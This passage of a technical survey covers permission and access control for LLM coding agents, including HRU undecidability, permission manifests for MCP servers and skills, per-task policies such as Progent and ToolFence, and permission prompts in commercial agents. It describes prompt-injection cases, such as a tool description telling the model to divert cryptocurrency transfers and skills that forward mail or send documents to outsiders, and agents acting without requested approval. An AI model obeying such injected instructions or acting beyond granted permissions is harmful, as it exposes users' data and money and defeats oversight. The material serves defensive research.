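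Eisenach and colleagues allow agents to do more. Their agents may write new programs freely, but a program becomes a tool only when the agent next starts, after the harness has checked it. The program can use only permissions the agent already holds. An agent may also edit its own copy of its standing instructions, but only a human can publish changes to the shared version from which other agents start. The agent can change its own later behaviour this way, but it can never write to the file that contains its grant. The design depends on the check at loading, and Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that malicious source code cannot affect the machine while the harness loads it.

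### Reading through another program's output

The right to read can also spread from one subject to another. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a research group that uses a coding agent to work on a fluid simulator. Some of the simulator's files contain unpublished or licensed scientific models. The compiler has to read these files to build the program, but the agent must not, because anything it reads goes into a transcript that leaves the machine.

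Roy found that no control capable of enforcing a rule could identify which program was reading a file. Five of the 15 routes by which the protected text could reach the agent were covered by neither the harness's permission rules nor its sandbox. The build can also return protected content, because an error message may quote the line that the compiler rejected and the finished program contains numerical constants from the models. The study covers a single installation, and Roy classified the routes alone, mostly by reasoning rather than testing. The finding that builds can return protected content depends less on these details, since any agent that corrects its own errors needs to see the compiler's messages.

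Roy considers moving the files to a separate account, which would build the program for the agent and filter the reply. Protection of the files would then depend on the filter. If it returns only "pass" or "fail", the agent can no longer see what to correct, but returning the full message would reveal some of the protected text to the agent.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes an "indirect" right to read, which one subject holds over a second subject that can read a file. In the formal version, a command gives the first subject the right to read the file and then immediately removes that right. The access matrix is the same before and after, but this still counts as a leak because data could have passed in between.

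The worked example contains a similar gap. The main agent has no right to read the installed plugin's files, which might include the firm's key to the accounting service, but it may invoke the plugin, which does read them. If the plugin returns an error message that includes the key, the agent can read the key there. A full calculation of effective permissions would therefore need a second rule: a subject that can invoke a program and see its output may be able to read whatever the program reads.

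### Whether a right can ever leak

The calculation for the firm was easy because the four subjects and four objects never changed. Harrison and colleagues asked whether a similar calculation is possible for every system of access rules. Their model has a finite set of rights and a finite set of commands. A command first tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells of the matrix. If they are, it carries out a fixed series of operations. There are six kinds of operation: entering a right in a cell, deleting a right from a cell, creating a subject or an object, and destroying a subject or an object. For example, one command creates a file and enters the right "own" for the process that made it. Another lets the owner give somebody else the right to read the file.

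A command leaks a right if it enters that right in a cell that did not contain it immediately before. A starting matrix is safe for the right if no sequence of commands, however long, produces a leak. Such a leak can be legitimate, since owners often share files on purpose. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted subjects from the matrix before testing it, to find out whether the right could spread without their help.

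This step is harder with agents. The operator may trust the main agent not to give away access, but if a stranger can modify a skill that the main agent loads, the stranger can influence what the agent does. The test should therefore exclude a subject as trusted only if everything it loads is also trustworthy.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every set of commands and every starting matrix, whether the matrix is safe for a given right. They showed that an access matrix can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject that owns the next one, and the rights stand for the symbols and the machine's current state. When the machine needs another cell, a command creates another subject. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks if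 and only if the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it will.

The theorem concerns a right appearing anywhere in the matrix. An administrator would more often ask whether a particular subject, such as the sub-agent, could ever gain a particular right to a particular file. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, proved that this question is undecidable too. They also corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, neither of which affects its main theorem.

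Undecidability rules out a single method that correctly determines whether any given system is safe, although such a method exists under some restrictions. Even without those restrictions, it may still be possible to prove that a particular system is safe.

| Restriction on the system | Can an algorithm always decide safety? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Nothing can be deleted or destroyed | No |
| Nothing new can be created | Yes, but probably only in exponential time |
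| Each command performs a single operation | Yes |
| The specific rules studied by Jones, Lipton and Snyder in 1976 | Yes, in time proportional to the size of the system |

Harrison and colleagues proved the results for systems without creation and for single-operation commands. *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, lists the result for systems without deletion and draws on a 1978 paper by Harrison and Ruzzo. The linear-time result appears in O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter.

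Creation is central to these results. If nothing new can appear, the matrix has a fixed number of cells and can take only a finite number of forms, so a computer could in principle examine them all. If commands can create subjects, the matrix can grow without limit. Single-operation commands avoid the problem because a command that creates an object cannot also give anyone rights over it. New objects are then interchangeable, so the analysis needs to consider only a few of them. Harrison and colleagues did not consider systems limited to such commands realistic. An agent that writes a script, for instance, creates the file and becomes its owner in one step.

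A real computer has limited storage, so the question is decidable, but it is not easy. An agent that keeps writing scripts and starting sub-agents also gives an administrator a much larger matrix to examine than a machine with a fixed set of installed programs does.

Creation also matters for a more practical reason. Tripunitara and Li give the example of a configuration file that does not exist yet. Many programs look for such a file by name, so a safety test that covers only existing files would miss it. If a more privileged subject will load a file, the rule for effective permissions should therefore treat the right to create it like the right to modify it.

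Designers can choose rules that make the question easy to answer. In Eisenach and colleagues' harness, a new sub-agent's grant can never exceed its parent's, and no agent can issue a grant to itself. Nobody has to examine every possible sequence of sub-agents, because the grant at the top limits them all. Eisenach and colleagues proved this only for the records that agents can write, and a person can still widen a grant later. Such limits also depend on the system detecting every relevant change. The limit proposed in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) fails if the monitor misses a change to the agent's stored state.

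Other harnesses restrict sub-agents less. According to *Harness Engineering*, sub-agents in OpenCode inherit only their parent's deny rules. They cannot start further sub-agents by default, but a user can allow it, with no fixed limit on the number of levels. Chen, Jing and colleagues found that sub-agents in Codex have the same authority as the main agent. Each can use that authority on its own, so starting more of them adds no check on the main agent.

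All these results concern what a subject is permitted to do. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about what an agent will do. It shows that no algorithm can predict in general whether an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. Limiting the agent's context and running time makes the question decidable, but still too hard to answer in practice. The paper also shows that agents that are safe individually can behave unsafely as a group, so testing the main agent and the sub-agent separately would not establish that they are safe together.

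## Declaring what a tool, plugin or skill may do

An administrator filling in an access matrix has to know which permissions each artefact needs. Phone systems get this information from developers. For example, an Android app comes with a manifest that lists the permissions it may need. Somebody approves them, and the operating system refuses the rest. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) treats such a list as a standard part of an agent's skill, alongside its description, workflow, tools and version information.

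A tool's list of permissions (its manifest), the approval of that list and its enforcement can each fail separately. An accurate manifest has no effect if no component enforces it, and strict enforcement achieves little if the manifest allows almost everything. Many agent configurations declare no permissions at all. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* reports a survey of 10,008 public code repositories that found declared permissions in only 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files. In the same repositories, a third of the files for GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated build jobs, declared permissions. The program that searched for declarations was unreliable on agent files, so the figure of 31 is rough, but the difference is large.

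### A permission list for MCP servers

The firm's accounting plugin may start an MCP server on the clerk's own machine, where the server can normally read and change whatever the clerk can. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each server a manifest and runs it in a container that enforces the manifest.

To build their permission list, Bühler and colleagues collected 16 uses of agents, such as customer support and route planning, from 11 papers and matched the actions involved to Android permissions. Comparing the result with macOS's permission model led them to drop permissions tied to phone hardware, such as body sensors, and to merge similar ones, such as precise and approximate location. Finally, they added the clipboard, running processes and environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts and often include access keys. They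 call the entries "capabilities", but the entries are classes of permission, not unforgeable tokens.

A manifest briefly describes the server and lists the types of access it needs. The accounting server's manifest might list reading files and outgoing network access. These entries are too general to enforce, so the user narrows them when the server starts, for example to the September folder and the address of the accounting service. If the agent requests something outside the manifest, such as an environment variable, the enforcement program aborts the run. A developer can write fixed details into the manifest, such as the only address the server ever contacts, but if the folder changes with every task, the user has to consent each time.

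Most existing servers have no manifest, so Bühler and colleagues built a generator that derives one from a server's source code and documentation. A small model, GPT-5 mini, reads the repository and drafts the minimum set of permissions five times, giving a reason for each permission. A larger model, GPT-5, merges the drafts and can check them against the code. Ordinary software rejects any entry that is not on the permission list or has no reason attached.

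### How accurate the derived manifests are

Bühler and colleagues took the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars from a directory of about 6,000 and generated a manifest for each of the 296 they could use. Outgoing network access appeared in 83.1% of the manifests, reading environment variables in 79.6%, reading files in 74.1% and writing files in 49.3%.

The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% comes from developers' judgements of whole manifests for a small subset of the 296 servers. Bühler and colleagues sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 74% of them never replied. The published percentages correspond to 17 manifests accepted, 4 rejected and 4 still under discussion, so 80.9% is the share accepted among the 21 decided cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 60% and 92%, and developers who reply may differ from those who don't.

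In a second test, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, 24 each. With 17 possible permissions per server, this gave 816 yes-or-no decisions, and the generator agreed with the researchers on 787 of them (96.5%). But only 28 of the 48 manifests (58%) matched completely. The generator left out a permission in 23 of the 29 mismatches and added one in the other six. None of the developers who replied had pointed out a missing permission, so they may have checked less thoroughly than the researchers.

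### What the container stops

Each server runs unmodified in its own Docker container, an isolated environment that starts with no privileges. The enforcement program makes only the approved folders visible, read-only where that is enough, and passes in only the approved environment variables. It also looks up the IP addresses of the approved hosts and sets the container's firewall to allow traffic only to those addresses.

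This arrangement leaves some gaps. The container installs the server's package before it restricts network access, so code that runs during installation is not subject to those restrictions. A firewall rule that allows an IP address also allows traffic to any other site at that address. Access to cameras and microphones is all or nothing.

Bühler and colleagues first tested a server they had written to steal a private access key. It stole the key when it ran without restrictions. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it. When they also limited its file access, it could not read the key. They then tested 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. The container fully blocked eight attacks, including one by a map server whose code secretly replaced the map service's address with another. It did not stop five others. The remaining server combined several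 attacks, and the container stopped only those that needed system resources.

The five successful attacks either stayed within the server's permissions or did not involve a resource the container controls. One exploited a flaw in how a server queried a database it needed. In another, the description of a server that told the time contained instructions for the model to divert cryptocurrency transfers, which the model would make through a different server's tool.

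The manifests in these tests also came from trustworthy sources. For four servers, they described the non-malicious originals, and for the other ten, the researchers wrote them. In practice, a malicious publisher might write the manifest, or a generator might produce it from the malicious code. Either could list the attacker's address as one the server normally needs, and the user would have to notice it.

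The container slows servers only slightly. Starting a server in it took about 0.1 to 0.4 seconds longer, and common operations such as reading a file took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Linux. An agent usually waits far longer than that for the model's next reply.

### Manifests for skills

A container can limit a server's code, but a skill has much of its effect through the agent that reads it. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore attaches the manifest to the skill and checks the agent's tool calls. Each manifest entry names a permission, such as posting to the web, and specifies whether to allow it, refuse it or ask the user. An entry can also set a condition, such as allowing the agent to write only inside the working folder.

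When the agent loads a skill, the skill's entries join the session's policy, along with the organisation's defaults and anything the user has approved. Before each tool call, a hook looks up the permission the call requires. If no entry covers it, the hook blocks the call or asks the user, who can approve it once or for the whole session. A session approval keeps the entry's original conditions, so a clerk who approves writing in the working folder does not also allow writing in other folders. However, the policy pools the entries of all loaded skills, so an agent following one skill's instructions could apparently use a permission that only another skill declared.

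Since a command can start a script, a second model reads each command and any script it refers to, and lists the permissions they would need. In one test, someone had added a "backup" script to a document-editing skill that would send the document to an outside server. The second model found that the script needed permission to post to the web, which the skill's manifest did not include, so the hook blocked the command. This check also suits scripts that an agent has just written, since it reads the file when the agent tries to run it.

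To test whether their permission list was complete, Pan and colleagues read 1,260 skills from a public marketplace. The list had a category for 1,407 of the 1,408 uses of resources they found. This result does not show whether the categories are narrow enough to separate safe uses from harmful ones.

They also tested 50 skills, each in a safe version and in malicious versions, with three coding agents. Malicious instructions that blended in with the skill succeeded in 35.3% of runs without the system and 20.7% with it. For blunt malicious instructions, the rate fell from 36.7% to 18.0%. Results differed widely between agents, with the success rate of blended attacks falling from 24% to 6% on OpenAI's Codex and from 78% to 54% on Google's Gemini CLI. In the runs with blended attacks, the agents completed 80.6% of the legitimate tasks with the system and 87.1% without it, and Codex accounted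 for the whole drop. The agents also used 24.7% more tokens on average with the system.

Pan and colleagues consider these results a lower bound on the protection, because the test automatically approved every permission a skill declared, and a real user might refuse some. But the test also favored the protection, because two of the researchers wrote the manifests from the safe versions of the skills, so no manifest contained a permission that only the attack needed. A malicious publisher could declare that the document skill posts to the web, and the backup script would then pass the check unless the user objected.

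Many of the attacks that still succeeded used permissions the skill legitimately had. One malicious instruction made an email skill forward every incoming message to an outside address, which takes the same permissions as sending ordinary mail. Pan and colleagues suggest restricting network permissions to named domains, but this would not stop the forwarding, because forwarded and ordinary mail go through the same mail service. The manifest would have to limit the recipients. Another instruction made the agent replace politically sensitive words in a document. The agent had to edit the document anyway, so no limit on reading and writing files could have prevented this.

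### Finding permissions a task does not need

A manifest describes a skill, but what the skill needs depends on the request. Per-task policies such as Progent's address this by limiting the tool calls themselves. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks inside the skill for actions the request doesn't require. One real skill it describes, "deep-work", records working sessions and charts them. When a user asks only to see the chart, the skill also directs the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and collect details of the machine.

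In their definition, an action is excessive for a request if it is of a sensitive type, such as sending data out, and the request either does not authorise it or does not need it. For an action *a* and a request *p*, this can be written as:

Excessive(a, p) = Sensitive(a) and (not Authorised(a, p) or Unneeded(a, p))

SkillScope tests whether a skill needs each action that looks suspicious. It first turns the skill's instructions and scripts into a graph of actions, and a model flags those that do not seem to fit the skill's stated purpose. It then generates requests that should lead the agent to each flagged action. The agent carries out each request twice, once with the complete skill and once with the action removed. If the second run still does what the user asked, the action was unnecessary. A model compares the two runs and checks whether the request authorised the action.

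Wu and colleagues labelled 200 skills by hand, half of which contained excessive actions. SkillScope found 95 of those 100 and wrongly flagged six of the other 100. A model that judged whether actions were necessary without running anything found 82 and wrongly flagged 25, so the replays make detection considerably more accurate. The replays have to reach the suspicious action, however, and Zhou and Zhang list this coverage as one of the method's dependencies. In the labelled set, the generated requests triggered 249 of 261 possible paths.

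The system then examined 68,312 public skills and confirmed excessive actions in 6,590, or just under 10%. These actions involved written instructions in 5,541 of the skills and scripts in 1,498, with some overlap. A manifest generator that read only the scripts would therefore miss most of the skills with excessive actions.

The replay test defines need narrowly, by whether removing a step changes the result. If an accounting skill saves a backup before changing a file, removing that step usually leaves the result the same, but the firm may well want the backup.

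SkillScope limits the excessive actions it finds by rewriting the skill so that each one happens only when the request calls for it. In the labelled set, occurrences of excessive actions in tasks fell from 472 to 54 (88.56%), and the agents still completed every legitimate task tested. But each condition is a sentence in the skill's instruction file, so it works only if the model follows it. In some of the remaining cases, the model overlooked the condition among the surrounding text. A company that needs a hard limit could use the findings to write a stricter manifest and have a separate component enforce it.

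### Finer resources and fixed tiers

Permission to use a calendar or read files often covers far more than a task requires. In *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), each permission pairs an action with a position in a hierarchy of resources. For instance, permission to read `Year(2026)::Month(October)::Day(15)` covers one day's calendar events. The application's developers define the hierarchy and specify which permissions each operation requires, and the user decides which to grant. The scheme also covers web pages, where the developers map parts of a page to resources.

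When an agent requests an operation, the system starts with the resources the operation needs and subtracts those that each granted permission covers. It allows the operation only if nothing is left. Suppose the agent asks to read the invoices for August and September. If it has permission to read only August's, September's remain and the system refuses. Adding permission to read September's would leave nothing, so the system would allow the request. Permission to write September's would not help, because the system checks each action separately.

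The developers also write the subtraction function. Sharma and Grossman argue that the check is safe as long as this function never returns resources outside the original need. That condition is too weak, since a function that always returned nothing would satisfy it and cause the system to allow every request. The function must also never discard a resource that no grant covers.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrate the system with two case studies, a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking that involves a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. Such examples can show that the scheme is able to express useful limits, but not how often developers map an operation to the wrong permission. The design trusts the application but not the agent. If the agent wrote a tool, however, it would be the tool's developer and would write the mapping meant to restrain it.

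*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* takes a coarser approach, assigning each agent to one of five fixed tiers. Read-only agents can search and read. Operations agents, which handle version control and deployment, and specialists, which write code, can also use the command line. Scribes write only to declared paths, and orchestrators can use any tool. Each agent's definition names its tier and lists its tools. If it lists a tool that the tier doesn't allow, the software reports an error and doesn't pass the definition to the coding program.

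In the tests, the check passed all 237 genuine definitions and rejected all 15 that the researcher had deliberately given too many tools. As the paper acknowledges, this shows only that the check works as designed. It catches a mismatch between an agent's tier and its tools, but not an agent that someone has put in too high a tier. After installation, Claude Code refuses tools outside an agent's list, while Codex and Windsurf have little or no such enforcement for agent definitions.

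In all five designs, the policy comes from somewhere other than the agent it restricts.

| Design | What it controls | Who writes the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bühler and colleagues | An MCP server's access to files, secrets and the network | The server's developer, helped by a generator; the user adds folders and addresses |
| Pan and colleagues | Tool calls in a session that uses skills | The skill's author, the organisation and the user |
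| Wu and colleagues | Single actions within a skill | An analysis program run by a marketplace or user |
| Sharma and Grossman | Resources inside an application or web page | The application's developers define permissions; the user grants them |
| *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* | The tools available to an agent | The organisation defines the tiers; the author of the agent definition selects one |

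### Who declares permissions for a tool the agent has just written

A script written by an agent has no outside developer to write its manifest. The agent could write the manifest, a program could derive it from the code, or the operator could set it before the agent writes the script. The comparison below is based on analysis, not experiments.

The script for scanned invoices only needs to read the September folder and return the totals, but the lines copied from a help page also send each invoice to an outside address.

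If the agent writes the manifest, it may list only the September folder, because that is all the task requires, or it may add the outside address, because the script connects to it. The help page that influenced the script is still in the model's input and can influence the manifest too. A signature on the manifest would show who issued it but not whether its contents were reasonable.

When an agent can edit its script's manifest, listing too few permissions does little damage, because the script fails and the agent adds the missing permission and retries within seconds. But if nobody else has to approve that change, the manifest places no real limit on the script. Listing too many permissions causes no failure, so nobody has a reason to check the list. An agent trying to finish its task therefore has more reason to request too many permissions than too few.

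A perfect generator would include the outside address in a manifest derived from the code, because the script connects to it. The manifest would list what the code does, but permissions should reflect what the code is supposed to do, so approving the list automatically would approve the leak. The generator can also miss information that is not in the code. If the script receives a folder name when it starts, the code shows that it reads a folder, but not which one.

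If a derived list omits something the script needs, a legitimate script stops working and the clerk loses time. An unnecessary addition can expose data without causing a visible fault. Omissions may be more common, since the hand-checked manifests of Bühler and colleagues had 23 omissions and six additions, though those manifests were for published servers. The list also has to be derived again whenever the agent edits the script. Bühler and colleagues spent $99.25 on generating two sets of manifests for 296 servers, or about 17 cents per manifest. A forty-line script should cost less, but an agent that rewrites it every few minutes would have to wait for the analysis each time.

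The operator could instead set one rule for every script that an agent writes. Under this rule, a script may read the current task's input folder and write to a temporary folder, but it may not make network connections. The outside connection would then fail, however the copied lines got into the script. A useful script that fetches exchange rates would also fail. If useful scripts fail often, staff may ask for broad exceptions or start running the scripts under their own accounts.

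An operator's rule that is too permissive by mistake affects more than one script. For example, if the operator sets the input folder to the whole accounts drive, every agent-made script can read the payroll until someone corrects the setting.

| Who writes the manifest | Cost if it allows too little | Cost if it allows too much |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | A short delay, after which the agent asks for more | One script has excess access, and no failure draws attention to it |
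| A program that reads the code | A legitimate script fails, and someone has to correct the list | Unwanted behaviour in the code receives permission |
| The operator, in advance | A whole class of useful scripts fails | Every agent-made script has the excess access |

The three sources work better together. Let O be the set of permissions in the operator's rule, A the set the agent requests, and C the set derived from the code. The harness grants only the permissions in both O and A (O ∩ A), and starts the script only if every permission in C has been granted.

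In the example, O allows reading the September invoices and writing to the temporary folder. A contains only reading the invoices, so O ∩ A also contains only that. C contains reading the invoices and connecting to the outside address. The connection is not in O ∩ A, so the harness does not start the script and can report which permission caused the problem.

If the agent had also requested the outside address, the result would be the same, because O does not include it. If the generator had overlooked the connection, the script would start, but a container enforcing O ∩ A would block the connection. The operator's rule is therefore the protection that does not depend on a model. The agent's request can only narrow that rule, and the derived list can catch a problem before the script runs. Pan and colleagues' system already works partly this way, because it compares the permissions inferred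 from a script with a list that the agent did not write.

The operator has to keep the rule where the agent cannot change it, or the agent could set O as well as A. NVIDIA advises protecting all configuration files this way.

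## Granting rights for a task and asking the user

A manifest limits what a tool, plugin or skill may do in any task, but most tasks need much less than the manifest allows. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a common type of access token. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository. But a token limited to those two tools would stop the assistant from doing its next task, which may be to fix a failing build.

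Permissions for a task need limits that software can check, and there must be a way to widen the permissions if the agent turns out to need more access. Widening them is the harder part, because a prompt injection can lead an agent to ask for more access, just as a legitimate task can.

### Rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a check between the agent and its tools. The check applies a policy, a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. A condition can require an exact value, a value from a list, a number below a limit or text that fits a pattern. For the clerk's invoice task, the policy might contain three rules.

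| Effect | Tool | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Read file | The file is in the September invoice folder |
| Allow | Send mail | The recipient is the finance manager |
| Forbid | Send mail | The attachment comes from the payroll folder |

Suppose the agent tries to mail a payroll file to the finance manager. Progent checks the two rules for sending mail, starting with the forbid rule, and applies the first one whose conditions hold. The forbid rule matches, so Progent blocks the call, even though the allow rule also matches. If the agent leaves out the attachment, only the allow rule matches and the mail goes out. Mail to a supplier matches neither rule, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. Progent makes these decisions without using a model, so text in an invoice cannot influence them.

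When Progent blocks a call, by default it returns an error with the reason and an instruction to try something else, so the agent can continue the task. A rule can instead stop the agent or leave the decision to the user.

A firm can also write generic rules, which apply to every task and take effect before the task's own rules. A task rule cannot override a generic rule, whether the generic rule forbids a call or allows it. If a generic rule lets agents read any file, for example, they can read the payroll in every task. Shi and colleagues state that the combined policy never allows more than the generic one, but under their procedure a task rule can allow any call that the generic rules do not cover. The firm therefore has to forbid explicitly whatever it wants to rule out.

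### Changing the rules during a task

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything an outsider could have written. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In the list, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent has to read mail, look up the account and post messages, so the model proposes allowing these three operations. Once the agent has found the account name, the model proposes limiting posts to that account. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. If that instruction deceives the model, the model may also propose allowing outgoing mail.

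Progent classifies each proposed policy as a narrowing or an expansion of the current one. A proposal is a narrowing if it allows only calls that the current policy already allows, and otherwise an expansion. Progent checks this with an SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can all hold at once. For example, limiting posts to one account is a narrowing. Allowing outgoing mail is an expansion, and so is an update that removes ten permissions and adds one.

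A change that narrows the policy takes effect without approval because the old policy already allowed every call that remains. An attacker cannot use hostile text to gain new access this way, though the text may make the task fail by removing a permission the agent needs. A change that expands the policy could give an attacker a new way in, so a person or a rule the user has set in advance must approve it first. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink, a property the paper calls "monotonic confinement".

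A narrower rule can still be wrong. If a hostile page supplies the account name, the new rule may allow posts only to the attacker's account. The earlier rule allowed posts to any account, including the attacker's, so narrowing it neither created nor removed this risk.

### Progent's results

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB), two benchmarks in which attacks use injected text to divert an agent from its task. They used GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the policies. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of tools the task needed.

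These tests approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the protection came from the policies the model wrote, not from refused requests. The first policy alone, with updates switched off, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Refusing every expansion gave a lower rate than any other automatic setting. Manual approval brought the rate to 0%, but this assumed a reviewer who would recognise and reject a malicious address. The tests did not measure how real users decide.

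*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's updates may relax its limits when a tool's result contains hostile instructions. The solver ensures that such updates need approval, but the approver still has to refuse them. Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo relaxed the limits, so a reviewer would have had few to consider. However, the goals of many AgentDojo tasks are clear from the request, and open-ended work might produce more of these updates.

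GPT-4o is also an old model, and some newer ones resist injection better on their own, which leaves less for Progent's rules to prevent. The rules still helped with Claude Sonnet 4, reducing the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

### A capability for one task

Progent keeps its rules in a central list. With capabilities, the agent instead holds a token for each thing it may do. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, define a capability for an MCP tool as:

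c = (t, params, scope, ttl, σ)

Here t is the tool, params restricts its arguments, and scope is read, write or execute. ttl is the capability's lifetime, and σ is a cryptographic signature that ties the capability to the authority that issued it.

Suppose at 10:00 the firm issues the clerk's agent a capability for the payments tool. It covers September's records, allows only reading and lasts one hour. At 10:20 the agent requests the details of a September payment, and the system makes four checks before the tool runs.

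| Check | The call at 10:20 | A call that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent hold a valid capability for this tool? | Yes, a signed one for the payments tool | Sending mail |
| Do the arguments stay within params? | Yes, the payment is from September | Looking up an August payment |
| Is the operation within the scope? | Yes, looking up a payment is reading | Changing a supplier's account number |
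| Is the capability still valid at this time? | Yes, for another 40 minutes | The same look-up at 11:05 |

The five parts do not specify who may use the capability, so anyone with a copy might be able to use it. The harness should therefore keep capability tokens out of the model's input, because an injected instruction could get the agent to repeat them in a message. The five parts also do not limit the number of uses, so a one-hour capability to mail the finance manager could be used to send 500 messages.

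Two capabilities that are harmless alone can also cause harm together, for example when an agent reads a confidential file and then mails it. Acharya and Gupta propose a further rule for each pair of tools on whether one may follow the other. Such a rule would be too coarse for the clerk's task, which requires the agent to read records and then send mail. Acharya and Gupta have not implemented or tested the framework, so their figure of less than a millisecond for the capability check is an estimate.

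### When the agent lacks a right it needs

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) adds some of the missing limits. Its capabilities also specify where each argument must come from, at what stage of the task the agent may make the call, and how often. In one example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, but text injected elsewhere tells the agent to pay a different account. A check on only the tool and the amount would allow both payments, because these are the same. ToolFence requires the account number to come from the bill, so it refuses the payment to the other account. It would also refuse to pay the bill a second time.

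A model drafts these capabilities from the user's request and the trusted descriptions of the tools, without seeing any outside content. A conventional program enforces them with a Petri net, which allows a step only when the required tokens are in the right places. Permission tokens come from trusted authorisation. A tool's output can supply an argument, such as the account number in the bill, but it cannot produce the token needed to make the payment.

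The first plan may leave out a legitimate step. For example, if a user asks the agent to reply to an email and attach a named file, the agent may have to search a cloud drive that the plan did not mention. ToolFence turns this call into a proposal instead of running it or treating it as a violation. The agent cannot approve the proposal itself. A separate model assesses whether the user's request requires the missing capability. If it does, this model issues a limited grant, and the enforcement program checks the call again. Similar calls can then use the grant without a new review.

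On AgentDojo, with the model Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to 0%. When there was no attack, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed fell by 2.0 percentage points. In a timed subset, tasks took 1.63 times as long with ToolFence as without protection, and 12.95 times as long with CaMeL, which tracks the origin of data more strictly.

Because the judge is a model, an agent can continue without waiting for a person. But the judge decides whether a step is necessary, not whether the firm permits it. It could correctly find that the clerk's agent needs the outside text-recognition service to read the scanned invoices, but sending the invoices there would still require approval from someone with the power to expand the grant.

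### Permission modes

Users rarely write rules for each tool. They more often choose a mode, which sets many rules at once. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness with four such modes.

| Mode | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Read-only | Read and search, but change nothing |
| Workspace-write | Edit files in the project; the harness asks before broad command-line or network use and refuses destructive commands |
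| Full-access | Carry out ordinary operations; checks on high-risk actions remain |
| Plan | Plan and inspect, but change no files or memory |

Agentao allows each call, denies it or prompts the user. It first refuses anything on a fixed list of unsafe operations. In read-only mode, it also refuses every tool that is not marked read-only. It then checks the deny rules for the current run, the rules of the application that contains the agent, and the rules of the mode, in that order, and stops at the first match. If no rule matches, it prompts the user when the tool's settings require confirmation and otherwise allows the call.

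Progent would block a call that no rule covers, but Agentao may allow it. The marks on each tool are therefore important, especially if the agent wrote the tool. Somebody other than the agent has to set the mark, because if an agent could mark its own script as read-only, the script could pass the check in read-only mode even if it changed files.

The application's rules come before the mode's, so under the published procedure an application rule that allows file edits would take effect even in plan mode. Jin and colleagues do not claim a formal safety guarantee, but their design records each decision, so an administrator can later see which calls the harness allowed.

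### How commercial agents ask for permission

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The products tended either to ask the user often or to leave decisions to a model that the user could barely control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action covered by a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission settings for the remote browser it operates, and it freely opened Gmail, which chat mode needed permission to use.

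The wording of a setting did not always match its effect. Claude's chatbot offered "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval" for each permission. With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking, and its log recorded that the call needed no approval. The user could prevent such automatic decisions only by blocking the tool. In Codex, automatic review was an explicit option that was off by default, but it applied to every tool in the session.

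Withdrawing a permission could be harder than giving it. Once a user had given Claude Cowork access to a folder, the researchers found no way to revoke it within the app. New sessions started without the access, but old sessions kept it, and the user could reopen them. Only six of the 21 research proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it.

The researchers examined these products only from the outside, and the companies may have changed them since. Even so, the Claude example shows that a firm should test what a setting does before relying on what its name suggests.

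### Approving a range of calls

A prompt that offers only "Allow once" and "Always allow" forces the user to choose between repeated interruptions and a broad permission. Limiting the permission to a project may not help, because in some products the limit determines when the permission applies but not which files the tool can reach (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026, *Options, Not Clicks*). A user who chooses "Always allow" for a search tool in the sales project may therefore let it search the whole home folder.

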